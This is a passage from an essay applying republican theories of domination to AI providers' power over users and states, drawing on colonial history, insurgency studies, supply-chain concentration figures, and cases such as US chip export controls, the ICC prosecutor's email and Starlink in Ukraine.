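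Hamilton argues that advertising and social media algorithms subject both individuals and political communities to domination. In one of his examples, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't give away the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he changes his behaviour because an algorithm might. The example shows how unused power can influence people, but a spoiled surprise is too trivial to count as a loss of freedom by Pettit's standard. Hamilton's more serious case is that a platform's owner could promote or suppress political content, and its users couldn't hold anyone to account. He notes that recent research dispels some fears that these algorithms radicalise people, but he thinks the power is objectionable whether or not anyone uses it.

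Hamilton's main addition is that the companies operate in many countries, so no one country's public can fully hold them to account, and that they release products faster than legislators can respond. As a result, companies make political decisions by default. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor, OpenAI blocked his access to try to end its campaign. Hamilton grants that this may have been reasonable, but he objects that a company with no public mandate was deciding who could run for office.

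Automation might also reduce domination. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and aren't made harsher by hunger or a bad mood. A taxpayer who used to fear an inspector with a grudge might well be freer if a model treated all returns alike. But anyone who could secretly alter the model would then have power over her and every other taxpayer at once. Sparks and Jayaram claim only that automation could reduce domination under the right conditions, which include citizens' ability to contest its decisions.

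### Domination without a dominator

*Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025) argues that developers can dominate people because markets leave innovators relatively free to build and release new technology, and that digital domination is a symptom of this economic order. The argument belongs to a radical branch of republicanism, which holds that legal and economic structures can dominate people, just as particular firms or persons can. Alex Gourevitch finds this view among nineteenth-century American labour reformers. A worker who owned no land or tools could refuse any particular employer, but he had to work for some employer to earn a living.

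Suppose that four companies sell models good enough for the tax office, and all four insist on the right to end the service on one month's notice. The office can refuse any one of them, but it cannot buy a model without accepting the notice clause. None of the four dominates the office before it signs. The radical view explains why replacing one provider with another may achieve little, and why contract and procurement law can matter as much as the conduct of any one firm.

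Pettit and Lovett reply that only agents, whether individuals or organised groups, dominate others, though structures make domination possible. Lovett imagines an island whose few slaveholders repent and leave. He argues that the former slaves may still be malnourished, but nobody dominates them any more. If domination needed no dominator, it would be hard to say whose power the victims were under, or how their situation differed from poverty or bad luck.

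Radical republicans can answer that the law and the market, unlike the weather, are made by people, who can change them. Pettit accepts much of this. He thinks a complaint about injustice always needs someone to answer it, but that this can be a bystander able to correct the injustice, usually the state, rather than a culprit. The tax office would then take its complaint about the notice clause to the legislature. This approach reserves "domination" for power that somebody holds, which is how the word is used here, without ignoring the conditions that create such power. This approach doesn't help much if the four companies are foreign and the legislature has no power over them.

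### Exit, consent and mere possibility

Defenders of the companies can say that competition protects users, who will leave a provider that treats them badly. Republicans can accept this where leaving is easy, as in the table's second row. Hamilton doubts that it is, and points out that someone who wanted to avoid Google's data collection would have to give up much of the internet, including for work. Even people who leave social media live under politicians whom its users helped elect. These points show that it's hard to do without providers altogether, but competition only requires that users can leave one for another. Four rival suppliers protect the tax office before it signs a contract. They protect it much less once it has built its software around one of them, and not at all if the same foreign government can give orders to all four.

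Another defence is that the users agreed to the terms. Consent can make interference harmless. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who is grateful to a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. But it matters whether he can get the key back on request. If he can't, his earlier consent explains how the friend got power over him, but it gives him no control over that power now. The tax office also agreed to its contract, perhaps under a minister who has since left, and the taxpayers never agreed to it.

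A deeper objection is that the ability to interfere is too common to be an injustice. Keith Dowding pointed out in 2011 that, for any person, some set of other people could always join together to stop her. Pettit and Christian List's answer is that a group dominates only when it is organised well enough to act as a single agent. A professor's students could drive him out of the classroom, but they don't dominate him because they have no common plan to do so.

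In 2017, Thomas Simpson identified a problem with this answer. Republicans rely on citizens to keep their government in check, and citizens can do this without being organised as one agent, for instance by filling the streets. If such a crowd is strong enough to restrain a government, it seems strong enough to dominate any individual.

Pettit now answers by distinguishing what is possible *for* an existing agent from the possibility *that* an agent with that power will come to exist. A master can beat his slave tonight, whereas a professor's students would first have to form a group able to expel him. But a group can dominate someone without having held a meeting. Hostile racists in a café dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would back him in telling the newcomer to get out.

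Pettit says that citizens who keep a government in check follow ready-made plans, such as voting or going to court, and that none of these is a plan for persecuting one person. Similarly, drivers who all follow the rules of the road can't use those rules to attack cyclists together. He concedes that a people could act outside its constitution, as Americans did when they introduced a new one in 1787, but he thinks this danger should worry us only as far as it is probable.

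This distinction applies well to AI providers. Five cloud companies might together be able to shut down every ministry in a country. On Pettit's account, they don't jointly dominate it as long as none has reason to expect the others to join in. If a law allowed their home government to order all five to stop service at once, the companies would have a shared plan, and whoever could give that order would dominate the country even if they never gave it.

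Pettit also requires the dominating party to know about its power. Oddly, this means that a company unaware that the tax office ran on its model would start to dominate the office only when a manager found out. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that such power will probably come to light anyway. Pettit agrees, but says this only makes domination likely in the future and doesn't mean it exists now, a difference that should hardly matter to an official deciding whether to sign the contract.

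### Domination or inferiority

Kolodny's larger disagreement, as Pettit reports it, is about what is wrong with slavery and similar relations. Kolodny thinks people object above all to being inferior, which means ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. Someone can be inferior by being under another's power, but also by having less influence over third parties or by getting less respect for no good reason. Inferiority also involves attitudes, since the stronger person must use or welcome the advantage, or the weaker person must submit to it. Kolodny also holds that only human beings can be superior to other human beings. He accepts that a company or a state can have power over a person, but he thinks it is "a kind of category mistake" to rank the person below it.

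Pettit answers that these are two different complaints, which people can draw from the same examples. He tests the difference with Henrik Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted this power, he would no longer make her inferior in Kolodny's sense, although the law would be unchanged. Kolodny's ideal therefore gives a weaker reason for changing the law. Pettit adds that it puts a burden on the weaker party, who can supposedly end her inferiority by becoming defiant.

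Tax officials may deal with a polite account manager and never feel that they rank below anyone, but they still can't collect taxes without the company. Pettit's account explains why this dependence is a problem. Kolodny could look behind the company to the people who run it, as he does with the state, which he says is "other people" once the robes and badges are gone. This would fit a founder who enjoys keeping ministers waiting, but the office would be just as dependent if the founder retired and a modest successor took over.

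The two accounts often have the same practical implications. Kolodny thinks unequal power is less objectionable when it is occasional, limited in scope or easy to escape, so he too has reason to want the office to be able to switch providers quickly.

### When the dependent party is a state

The tax office is part of a state, and on the republican view a state can be dominated even though it has an army and makes laws. Republicans hold that anything able to act intentionally on its beliefs and aims can suffer domination, and both Pettit and Kolodny treat states as collective agents with a will. Pettit assumes that the domination of a collective matters only because of how it affects the individuals in it.

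On that assumption, if an AI provider can make an elected government drop a law, every citizen loses some control over the laws, including citizens who have never used the provider's products. If the provider gains the same power over a dictator, his subjects lose no control, because they had none, though the provider may then dominate them too.

Hamilton cites 2010 work by Skinner, Pettit and Cécile Laborde on the need to protect states themselves from domination. Skinner included corporations with a potentially global reach among the threats. Hamilton draws on this to criticize Jamie Susskind, who wants each country to regulate AI for itself and thinks this places an extra burden on multinational companies. Hamilton argues that national regulation lets these companies act with impunity across borders, and he calls for supranational institutions like the European Union. By republican standards,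 the member states would then need some control over those institutions too.

States differ greatly in how exposed they are to domination by a provider. If a provider's staff, money and data centres are all in one country, that country's legislature can pass a law that lets a court keep the service running. The state may then be more likely to dominate the company than the reverse. A small country that buys the same service from abroad is closer to the first row of the table.

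It is less clear whether a provider dominates a country it has never supplied, because refusing to help someone is not obviously interference. Pettit says a state that turns away immigrants does not straightforwardly dominate them, although republicans may have other grounds for demanding that it admit some. Tom O'Shea, who writes about medical care, thinks republicans should also worry about arbitrary power to withhold help, such as transport for someone who can't walk far. On Pettit's narrower view, a company that declines to sell its model to a tax office leaves the office with the options it already had. But if the office buys the model, closes its old system and dismisses the people who ran it, the company can later take away something the office can't do without.

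## What earlier technological superiority achieved

The tax office came under a provider's power by choosing to buy its model, but most of the people whom European states conquered in the nineteenth century had made no such choice. Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4% in 1914, according to an estimate that Daniel Headrick cites in the introduction to *Power over Peoples* (2010). To be that high, the 1914 figure must include countries that European settlers governed, such as the United States, but the expansion was still very fast. If better technology caused it, a large lead in AI might have similar results. But states with much better technology than their opponents have also failed to rule them, so a technological lead must bring control only under certain conditions.

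### Steamboats, quinine and machine guns

Headrick asked how Europeans were able to acquire empires, while most historians had asked why they wanted them. For four centuries, malaria and other diseases had kept Europeans out of most of Africa. In the nineteenth century they learned to take quinine to prevent malaria. Steam-powered gunboats took them into rivers and shallow seas that sailing ships couldn't enter, and new firearms let small forces defeat large ones. These inventions depended on one another, since an expedition had to survive disease before it could use its weapons. Headrick considers technology necessary but not sufficient to explain these conquests.

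The battle of Omdurman, near Khartoum, shows how large a technological advantage could be. On 2 September 1898, the British general Herbert Kitchener fought the Khalifa, ruler of the Mahdist state in Sudan. According to British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman*, Kitchener had 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers, with 44 artillery pieces and 20 Maxims, an early machine gun. Ten steamers on the Nile carried another 36 guns and 24 Maxims. The Khalifa probably had about 50,000 men, who mostly carried spears, swords and outdated rifles.

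EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* puts Kitchener's losses at 48 dead and 434 wounded, and Sudanese casualties at about 10,000. An editor's note to Winston Churchill's eyewitness account of the battle gives 10,000 Sudanese dead, which would make total casualties higher. The battle broke the Mahdist state, but the Khalifa evaded capture until November 1899, and the National Army Museum's *The Battle of Omdurman* describes the peace that followed as fleeting. Britain and Egypt then governed Sudan until 1956.

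Even in this one-sided battle, the side with better technology relied on local people. More than two-thirds of its soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese. Modern weapons made them far more deadly, but Kitchener had these troops only because Britain had occupied Egypt in 1882 and controlled its army.

Technology also affected how the conquerors saw themselves. Headrick credits the historian Michael Adas, who wrote *Machines as the Measure of Men* (1989), with the argument that Westerners took their technology as proof of religious, cultural and even biological superiority over non-white peoples. Anyone who believed this could easily conclude that people who built railways had a right to govern people who didn't. Rousseau's argument against the right of the strongest doesn't quite answer this claim, because the claim bases the right to govern on merit and treats strength only as evidence of merit.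 Headrick answers that superior technology lets its owners do more, such as travel faster or kill more efficiently, which is different from moral superiority. The belief was false but still useful to the conquerors. Rulers need a loyal staff, as Weber noted, and officials are likely to serve more willingly if they think they are civilising a country rather than robbing it.

### Expansion without better weapons

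Europeans built overseas empires long before they had steamboats or machine guns. Sharman (2019), in *Empires of the Weak*, argues that they had no general military superiority over other civilisations between the late fifteenth and the late eighteenth century. This challenges the common explanation that constant warfare at home had given Europeans better guns, fortresses, drill and government, which they then used against everyone else. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman points out that the innovations behind Europe's so-called military revolution were absent from its expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. European states kept their big armies at home, and the people who went overseas were small bands of adventurers, modest expeditionary forces and employees of trading companies.

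Sharman's explanation of European success varies by place. In the Americas, diseases that Europeans brought killed much of the population. At sea, Europeans won largely by default, because Asian and African rulers cared about land and took little interest in naval war. On land in Asia and Africa, Europeans mostly deferred to powerful rulers and looked for local allies. A scholarly review of *Empires of the Weak* explains that they generally had to do both before they could set up a trading post. The Chinese and the Ottomans had also pioneered several of the technologies that European armies relied on. In a passage from the New York Journal of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman writes that Europeans knew they had little chance of defeating such empires.

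Headrick and Sharman agree that the Industrial Revolution changed the balance. According to a review in Connections, Headrick gives more weight to contingency in *Power over Peoples* than in his earlier work on the nineteenth century. He considers early Western technology little different from that of rival civilisations, and in some respects inferior. He attributes the British conquest of India more to tactics and organisation than to weapons, whereas Sharman puts more weight on local support for Europeans before industrialisation. Both explanations imply that having the best equipment was not enough. They also show how easily a conqueror's success can be attributed to the wrong cause. A Spaniard in sixteenth-century Mexico might have thought that steel swords and horses had won him an empire, although smallpox was a major cause of the victory.

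### A company that ruled

The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants and came to govern much of India. In a 2026 Bloomberg column comparing it to today's AI companies, Gautam Mukunda writes that the company minted coins, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. The soldiers, most of them Indian, swore loyalty to the company instead of the Crown.

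In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, one of India's richest regions, after the company's troops had defeated his army and its allies. The company was formally his revenue officer, so it still showed some of the deference that Sharman describes. But it now gave orders, in Weber's sense, rather than dictating terms, and it no longer needed trading profits to pay its soldiers because Bengal's taxpayers paid for the army that kept them obedient.

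Bengalis had no effective control over the company. According to Mukunda, it raised taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least one million people and perhaps as many as ten million.

The company also had influence over the government, but Parliament gradually restrained it. Mukunda writes that in the 1770s almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons held its shares or received money from it. Yet in 1773, when the company needed a public loan, Parliament passed an act regulating its government of India. An act in 1784 put its political decisions under a government board, and later acts took away its trading monopolies. Mukunda's description of the company as answerable only to its shareholders is therefore too strong for its last decades.

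In 1857 many of the East India Company's Indian soldiers rebelled. Britain put down the uprising and then took over the company's territory and army. The company could not resist, because its charter came from the British state and it had relied on British troops to survive the uprising.

This ended the company's power, but Indians remained under British rule until 1947. So a state may be able to stop a company from dominating people without making those people free. Mukunda uses this history to argue for limiting the AI industry's power now, and the East India Company's purchase of political influence is a good reason to worry. But no AI company has an army or a right to tax, and the East India Company did not acquire these through a great technological lead.

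### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This seemingly irresistible advantage did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe, backing a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia, and blockading the western sectors of Berlin. In 1946 the Soviet Union also rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control, which would have required other countries to accept inspections before the United States gave up its bombs. The United States did not get its way on any of these matters by threatening to use the bomb, and it supplied Berlin by air until the blockade ended.

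One reason was that the advantage was smaller than it looked. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. It could have used them to destroy several Soviet cities, but not to stop the Soviet army from marching into Western Europe or to govern the Soviet Union afterwards. A threat to use them was also hard to believe, since many Americans would have refused to kill a former ally's civilians to change the government in Prague.

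The American case doesn't rule out domination through a technological monopoly, because a more ruthless government might have built bombs faster and used them before its rival caught up. Four years also gave American leaders little time to build an arsenal and decide what to do with it. The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, although nobody knows whether Stalin planned one, but that is far short of ruling the Soviet Union. The case still shows that an enormous lead can give its holder little control over a rival, at least if the holder is unwilling to use it for mass killing.

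### Strong armies and weak insurgents

France, the Soviet Union and the United States also lost wars to insurgents who had no comparable weapons, despite using their own technology on a large scale. Headrick notes that all three controlled the air but lost on the ground, in mountains, forests, wetlands and cities. He concludes that "power over nature may be permanent, but power over people is often ephemeral".

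A single defeat may result from bad luck or bad leadership, so Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, collected 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Each war had to have caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side, and the rebels had to have fought as guerrillas, avoiding open battle and seeking civilian support. Lyall and Wilson counted a war as a win for the incumbent, meaning the government or occupying power, if the incumbent destroyed the rebels or ended the war without political concessions. They counted it as a draw if the incumbent met some of the rebels' demands and a loss if it met nearly all of them, so the United States could lose in Vietnam despite winning most of its battles there.

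Great powers won 81% of these wars before the First World War and only 40% afterwards. Lesser states' success rate fell from 80% to 33%. Lyall and Wilson also found that states with a larger share of the world's military and economic resources did better before 1918, but afterwards the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

Their explanation is that armies became too mechanised. Nineteenth-century soldiers mostly walked and got their food from local people, by paying, requisitioning or looting. They were often brutal, but this constant contact taught them the local languages and feuds, and they could tell who was helping the rebels. From 1917 onwards, armies increasingly relied on tanks, trucks and aircraft, which need fuel and spare parts from home and many soldiers to operate and maintain them. Their soldiers live on large bases and see villages from vehicles. Because they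 can't tell rebels from bystanders, they punish both, and bystanders may then decide they are safer with the rebels.

To test this, Lyall and Wilson calculated the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in each army the year before a war began and sorted the armies into four groups. For 167 wars between 1918 and 2005, they estimated that moving from the least to the most mechanised group reduced the probability of victory by 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 89%. They controlled for terrain, distance, regime type, foreign help for the rebels and several other factors. After 1945, incumbents that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the others won 41 of 103. This is weaker evidence, because a government may send helicopters when a war is already going badly.

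The study alone can't show that the vehicles caused the defeats. Lyall and Wilson had no direct measure of global media, and they measured nationalism only by whether the incumbent was a foreign occupier. They found that mechanisation mattered even among wars in the same decade, so a general trend is a less likely explanation. But some of their confidence intervals for other effects include falls of more than 100%, which is impossible for a probability. The direction of their results is therefore more trustworthy than the exact sizes.

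They also compared two American divisions that served in neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003–04.

| | 101st Air Assault Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Vehicles | 296, mostly unarmoured | 1,690 tanks and other armoured vehicles |
| Patrols per day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles (by a larger task force of 35,000 that included the division) |
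| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |
| Insurgent attacks per day | 5 | The highest known rate of any US Army division in Iraq |
| Own soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

In the 101st's area, tips from local people rose from none in May 2003 to about 370 a week by January 2004. The Army's Inspector General found that the 4th was "grabbing whole villages" because its soldiers couldn't tell who mattered. The 101st got better information but suffered more than twice as many deaths as the 4th. Lyall and Wilson call this comparison suggestive, but they surveyed only 25 soldiers and marines, and the 4th's area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace, where many people had reason to resent the Americans regardless of which vehicles they used.

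*Troops or Tanks* (Van Wie and Walden, 2022) examines British and American operations in Basra and Ramadi, Iraq, and concludes that how a unit uses its forces matters more than how many vehicles it has. A commander can order soldiers out of their vehicles, though Lyall and Wilson would answer that a mechanised division has fewer soldiers available to patrol on foot.

MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, rejects explanations that concentrate on either side's way of fighting. According to a summary by START, a research centre on terrorism at the University of Maryland, he found that colonial powers were significantly more likely to lose after 1918 and argued that colonial rule had lost its legitimacy. In the nineteenth century, international legal standards and agreements between colonial powers had supported that legitimacy. MacDonald's explanation fits Rousseau's claim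 that the strongest can't stay master by strength alone. His explanation and Lyall and Wilson's could both be true, since villagers who consider a government illegitimate are less likely to give its soldiers information.

### Using a technology and controlling it

A technological lead can also make a country richer than its rivals, and the wealth can later pay for influence or an army. The country that invents a technology, or dominates the new industries around it, does not always gain the most, though many people assume it does. Japan did not overtake the United States, although Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared it would because of its strength in semiconductors and consumer electronics.

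The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains such cases in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the book that Wellisz reviews. He argues that the most important inventions are general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which many industries can use. They take decades to affect a whole economy, and the country that gains most is the one whose firms adopt them most widely, even if someone else invented them. Around 1900, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. In Ding's account, it did so by spreading new ways of making machinery through many industries and training large numbers of ordinary engineers.

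Ding bases this on only a few industrial revolutions. In a 2025 podcast from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, he says he isn't fully explaining why Britain became a great power. He asks how technology would have made Britain the economic leader if technology was the driving force, but economic leadership is not the same as domination.

If AI is a general-purpose technology, Ding's theory counts against the idea that whoever has the best model will lead the world. A government that kept its best model in a guarded laboratory could fall behind a country whose hospitals, factories and tax offices all used a slightly worse model. AI may spread faster than electricity did, but adoption would still take time.

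A company can let the whole world use a technology while keeping control of it. A French factory that uses an American company's AI model over the internet depends on that company every day, whereas one that bought an electric motor in 1900 owned the motor, and no American inventor could switch it off. The more widely such a model spreads, the more people its provider could affect by withdrawing it.

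### When a lead became rule

Kitchener could use only as much force as he needed. His guns destroyed an army without destroying the country Britain wanted to govern, and his losses were too small to cause much opposition at home. Harry Truman, the American president from 1945, had a far more powerful weapon in the atomic bomb, but threatening to use it was useless for small demands because carrying out the threat would have been grossly disproportionate. In this respect, a provider that can suspend one ministry's service for a day is more like Kitchener than Truman.

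The weaker side must also be unable to get similar technology or a strong ally. Headrick writes that by around 1900 non-Western peoples were acquiring modern weapons and learning to use them as Europeans did, which made conquest harder. Foreign help can make up for a large technical disadvantage. Lyall and Wilson estimate that, between 1918 and 2005, an incumbent's probability of victory was 87% lower if the rebels had both foreign aid and a refuge in a neighbouring country. They found a smaller effect for mechanisation.

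Winning a battle is also much easier than governing the losers. The East India Company relied on Indian soldiers paid with Bengali taxes, so its rule could continue as long as enough people did their jobs. When the soldiers stopped obeying, the British state had to rescue the company and could then abolish it. Foreign occupiers in Lyall and Wilson's study were 59% less likely to win than governments fighting at home, perhaps because fewer people were willing to work for them or tell them who the rebels were.

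Lyall and Wilson thought no technology could replace the knowledge soldiers gain by walking through a neighbourhood and talking to people. All the wars they studied had ended by 2006, before any government had AI that could read and compare the messages of an entire population.

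## Leverage over states through chips, cloud services and models

A government can put pressure on a country without military force if that country depends on it for something essential. The economist Albert Hirschman explained why in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In the 1930s, Nazi Germany bought the crops of south-eastern European countries, often at prices nobody else would pay. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Either government could have stopped the trade, but only Bulgaria would have suffered badly. Hirschman concluded that the ability to interrupt trade is a source of power. A large state can create this power deliberately by offering terms so good that a smaller partner gives up its other customers.

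Hirschman mostly considered pairs of countries. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman studied networks, such as banking and the internet, in which most connections run through a few central points. A state with legal authority over a central point can watch what passes through it or cut others off. Farrell and Newman call the first power the panopticon effect, the second the chokepoint effect, and the use of either "weaponized interdependence". One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. American officials searched its records for terrorist funding after September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure.

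A company that runs an AI model on its own machines can do both of these things to its customers, and so can a government that can give the company orders.

### When a threat works

A threat to cut off a service should work if the dependent country expects to lose more before it can switch to an alternative than it would lose by complying. Whoever makes the threat must also be able to withstand the losses from carrying it out.

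Suppose a country's ministries, banks and hospitals use a foreign company's cloud service, and losing it would cost the country $1 billion a month. The company's home government threatens to cut off the service unless the country repeals a tax worth $12 billion. If the country can switch to another service in six months, refusing would cost it $6 billion, so it should keep the tax. If switching takes three years, refusing would cost it $36 billion, so it should give in.

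The country might still refuse if it doubts the threat. If it thinks there is only a one-in-four chance of a cutoff, its expected loss over three years is $9 billion, which is less than the tax is worth. It should also weigh any later demands that giving in would encourage, since it will be just as dependent next year.

Suppose the company earns $200 million a month from this country. A three-year cutoff would cost it $7.2 billion, and the country might never come back as a customer. Other countries might leave too. A company would therefore hesitate to make such a threat on its own initiative, but its home government might not hesitate, because most of the loss would fall on the company's shareholders.

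### Where AI supply is most concentrated

How long a country needs to switch suppliers depends partly on how many others there are. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration at each stage of AI supply as of July 2026, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of all market shares in per cent. Four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

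Akimitsu took the figures for mineral production from the US Geological Survey and most of those for chips and cloud services from market-research firms. His figures for the use of AI models come from OpenRouter, a platform through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Where a source grouped small suppliers together, he left their squared shares out of the sum, so his values are minimums.

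| Stage of supply | Largest share | Index | Shares counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | Company |
| Cloud services | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | Company |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 | Company |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor | about 57% | 4,174 | Company |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 | Company |
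| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 | Company |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 | Country |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | Country |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 | Country |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | Country |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration increases "upstream", from models to raw materials, while regulators and the public pay most attention to the models. He adds that competition authorities can do little about the most concentrated stages, because they can't create a second ASML or order a foreign state to share its refineries.

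The rise is less steady than this suggests. The index peaks at ASML's machines, in the middle of the chain, and copper mining scores only 1,206, less than cloud services. Akimitsu gives no index for AI processors because he has only the leading company's share, about 86%. Squaring that share alone gives almost 7,400, so processors probably belong near the top of the table.

The index also counts companies at one end of the chain and countries at the other. When Akimitsu instead groups newly released frontier models by their developers' countries, the index rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, almost the level for cobalt refining, though the 2026 figure covers only 23 models. Grouping by country better reflects what governments can do, since a government can give orders to every company on its territory.

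The OpenRouter data are also a weak proxy for model use because they leave out everyone who goes directly to a developer, including most chatbot users.

No index of this kind shows how long a buyer would need to switch, which matters most for a threat. But Akimitsu does explain why mineral suppliers threaten to withhold minerals rather than raise prices. If gallium makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by only a thousandth, but without gallium the factory can't make the chip at all.

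### American controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China without a licence. The rules also covered many foreign products made with American technology. The US government persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict equipment too, and the Dutch government had never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. The leverage in this case belonged to the US government rather than to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, which lobbied against losing one of its largest markets.

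Washington intended the controls to deny China the chips. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said a few weeks earlier that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The controls did not fit the model of a threat, because Washington made no demand that China could meet to have them lifted. They should therefore be judged by whether they held China back.

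People still dispute whether US controls on chip exports to China work. Chinese companies bought weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, until Washington tightened the rules a year later. Some rented chips in other countries or bought smuggled ones, and Huawei expanded its own chip production. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's weaker chips. Opponents of the controls consider this proof that they failed. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

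According to Akimitsu, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in his 2025 sample and American organisations released 68. Chinese models accounted for about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. So the controls did not keep China out of the field, although neither figure shows how good the models were or how many more China would have made with better chips.

China also had leverage, because the United States could not easily do without its magnets. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024, after which gallium prices outside China rose sharply. In April 2025, during a trade war, it restricted exports of several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and some Western car factories had to stop production. That summer, the United States lifted recent restrictions on selling chip-design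 software to China and let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip there. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, publicly linked the H20 decision to the agreement on magnets.

Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. The officials seem to have preferred a few years with worse chips to continued dependence. Few other countries could make this choice, because few have a company like Huawei that can supply alternatives.

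### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. Under the sanctions, American companies risked punishment if they provided services to Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

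Microsoft doesn't dispute that Khan lost his account, but it denies cutting off the court. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection". This leaves open whether Microsoft or the court's own staff disconnected him, and what Microsoft would have done if the court had refused. In either case, the pressure came from the American government, and Microsoft itself had no quarrel with the prosecutor.

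The court did not give way, even though Washington imposed sanctions on several judges as well. In July 2025 its judges refused an Israeli request to withdraw the warrants. This was partly because giving in would have harmed the court more than resisting. Khan could replace an email account within days, though the sanctions also affected his bank accounts, but the court would have lost its reputation as a court if it had dropped a case under pressure. A threat to shut down all of the court's computers, which store evidence and witness statements, might have been more effective.

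The court seems to have considered that possibility. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. Microsoft had already tried to reassure European governments in April 2025, when Smith promised that the company would go to court to fight any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. A promise to go to court offers more protection than a promise to behave well, because a judge might stop the order. But the judge would be American, and Microsoft might have to obey the order until it won.

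### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, is the clearest recent case of a company's owner influencing a war by deciding where a service works, though it is not an AI service. Ukraine's army came to depend on it within weeks of the Russian invasion in February 2022, after a cyberattack disabled another satellite network.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent drone boats packed with explosives towards the Russian fleet in Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the coast. Musk replied that there was none to turn off, and that he had refused an urgent request to extend coverage because granting it would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account. In both versions the boats had no connection, and Musk decided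 whether a US ally could carry out an attack.

A second incident is still disputed. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a Starlink shutdown in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, and that Ukrainian soldiers lost contact during a counterattack. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

These cases show a weakness in the invented example, which spread the country's loss evenly over each month. Ukraine could have bought other satellite terminals within a few months, but even that short a switching time is too long for a service like this, because soldiers who lose their connection during an attack may be killed within the hour.

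By 2025 it was less clear who could use Starlink as leverage over Ukraine. The Pentagon was paying for part of the service, and Reuters reported in February that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off if it refused a minerals deal. Musk denied this. Ukraine signed a deal at the end of April, on better terms than the first draft. But Washington had also suspended military aid and intelligence in March, so nobody can say how much Starlink contributed. Germany paid for Ukraine to use terminals from Eutelsat, a French company, though in April 2025 Ukraine had fewer than a thousand of them, compared with about 50,000 Starlink terminals.

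### Foreign access to Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. In April 2026, Anthropic released a preview only to selected organisations, mostly American companies, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model before release, but European Union (EU) institutions had no access. Schaefer (2026) warned in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that European banks and governments couldn't test their defences against it.

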